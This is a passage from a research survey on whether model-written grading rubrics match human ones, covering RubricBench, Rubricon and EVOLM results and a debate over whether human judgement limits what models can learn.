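Self-play can also bring in outside judgement through documents instead of labelled examples. SPICE, which writes questions from a collection of documents, averaged 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger. Yu and colleagues took these figures from SPICE's own report, so the comparison is approximate, but documents seem to have worked about as well as labels.

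### How closely model-written criteria match people's

A criteria writer that works without expert rubrics still needs to produce criteria that reflect what people want. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with *RubricBench*, a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the merged rubrics had four to six criteria.

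The researchers then had a judge choose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric written by the same model, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often four of the seven judges chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
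| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Since each judge applied both kinds of rubric, the gap comes from the criteria. More computation didn't close it. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two criteria chosen at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

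One request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate and doesn't specify whether this is a single deposit or a yearly one. At 3% a year, a single deposit grows to about 291,000, while yearly deposits grow to about 5.7 million. The human rubric requires a request for the missing information. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that requests the missing information.

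Safety requests produced the largest errors. With its own rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred answer in only 25% to 29% of pairs, depending on how it wrote the rubrics. With human rubrics, it did so in 89% to 91%. The human rubrics included conditions for refusing a request, which the models tended to leave out. Rubrics that pick the wrong answer this often would train a policy in the wrong direction.

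The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two of the judges in the table scored well below 50% without a rubric, which shows how misleading the pairs are. Newer models may also write better criteria than the tested models did.

Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best method starts from general criteria written by people. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations. That seems too harsh, because a criterion can be reasonable even if the annotators didn't include it. In a separate comparison, model-written criteria averaged 3.68 for necessity, only slightly below 3.83 for human ones. The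 larger problem is that the models leave out the few criteria that determine which answer is better.

Rubrics from EVOLM's trained writer matched the experts' ranking in 58% to 59% of pairs. With the same judge, GPT-4.1's rubrics did worse, at 52.5% on medical questions and 51.0% on research questions. Some disagreement might come from pairs that the experts scored almost equally. Leaving out these near-ties raised EVOLM's agreement to 68.7% on research questions but only to 59.0% on medical ones, so they don't explain the disagreement on medical questions.

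Part of the disagreement may come from EVOLM's small judge. Giving that judge the experts' rubrics, which GPT-4.1 applied, would show how much comes from the criteria.

More recent results are better but still far from a close match. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had GPT-5.1 write five rubrics for each task and kept the one that best separated a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. Further steps added missing criteria and removed misleading ones. The researchers then ranked answers from eight models under the generated and expert rubrics. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.39 to 0.52 on four benchmarks and 0.43 overall, which corresponds to agreeing on roughly two pairs in three. On RubricBench, the method matched human preferences 59.8% of the time, after excluding pairs with similar scores.

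Training on imperfect criteria can still improve a policy. Training on Rubricon's rubrics raised a 9-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by about a fifth under physicians' criteria. The method still relied on human input, because it had an expert-written example answer for each health question. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained on the physicians' own rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which takes much less time than writing them from scratch.

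### Whether human labels limit what a model can learn

Li and colleagues argue that "human judgment cannot supervise capabilities beyond its own", and Kwan and colleagues say that human-curated supervision limits learning to human performance. Their main precedent is the success of self-play in games. A rubric can only reward what its writer thought to include, and human rubrics can also be flawed. For example, Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

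Zhang and colleagues see the main problem as a mismatch between the model's priorities and people's. On this view, criteria can't be said to represent human aims unless human intent shapes them. In the savings question, for example, whether to ask for the interest rate or assume one depends on what the user wants, and being better at arithmetic wouldn't settle it. Even AlphaZero, which learned without human games, relied on people's definition of winning.

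The first argument is strongest when a model learns by imitating human answers, and weaker when people judge the model's answers, because people can often recognize better work than they can produce. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on the benchmark's own expert rubrics. In mathematics, human graders could tell that the proofs from *DeepSeekMath-V2* beat the best human entry in the Putnam competition. Judgement can still become a limit when an answer is as hard to check as to produce, as with a long research plan whose results won't be known for years.

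The models in these experiments show little sign of having reached such a limit. EvoRubric's 8-billion-parameter policy scored 45% on HealthBench, so physicians can still recognize much that is missing or wrong in its answers. These benchmarks also couldn't show that a policy had gone beyond human judgement, because an improvement that no physician had thought to include in the scoring criteria would earn no points.

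The two positions are compatible if people specify the aims and the model works out how to meet them. RubricBench suggests that specifying the aims might not take much work, since two human criteria per request were more useful than a full rubric from the model. A developer could have people write two criteria and let the model add the rest. As the list grows, the developer would need to give the human criteria a veto or a protected share of the reward so that they keep their influence.
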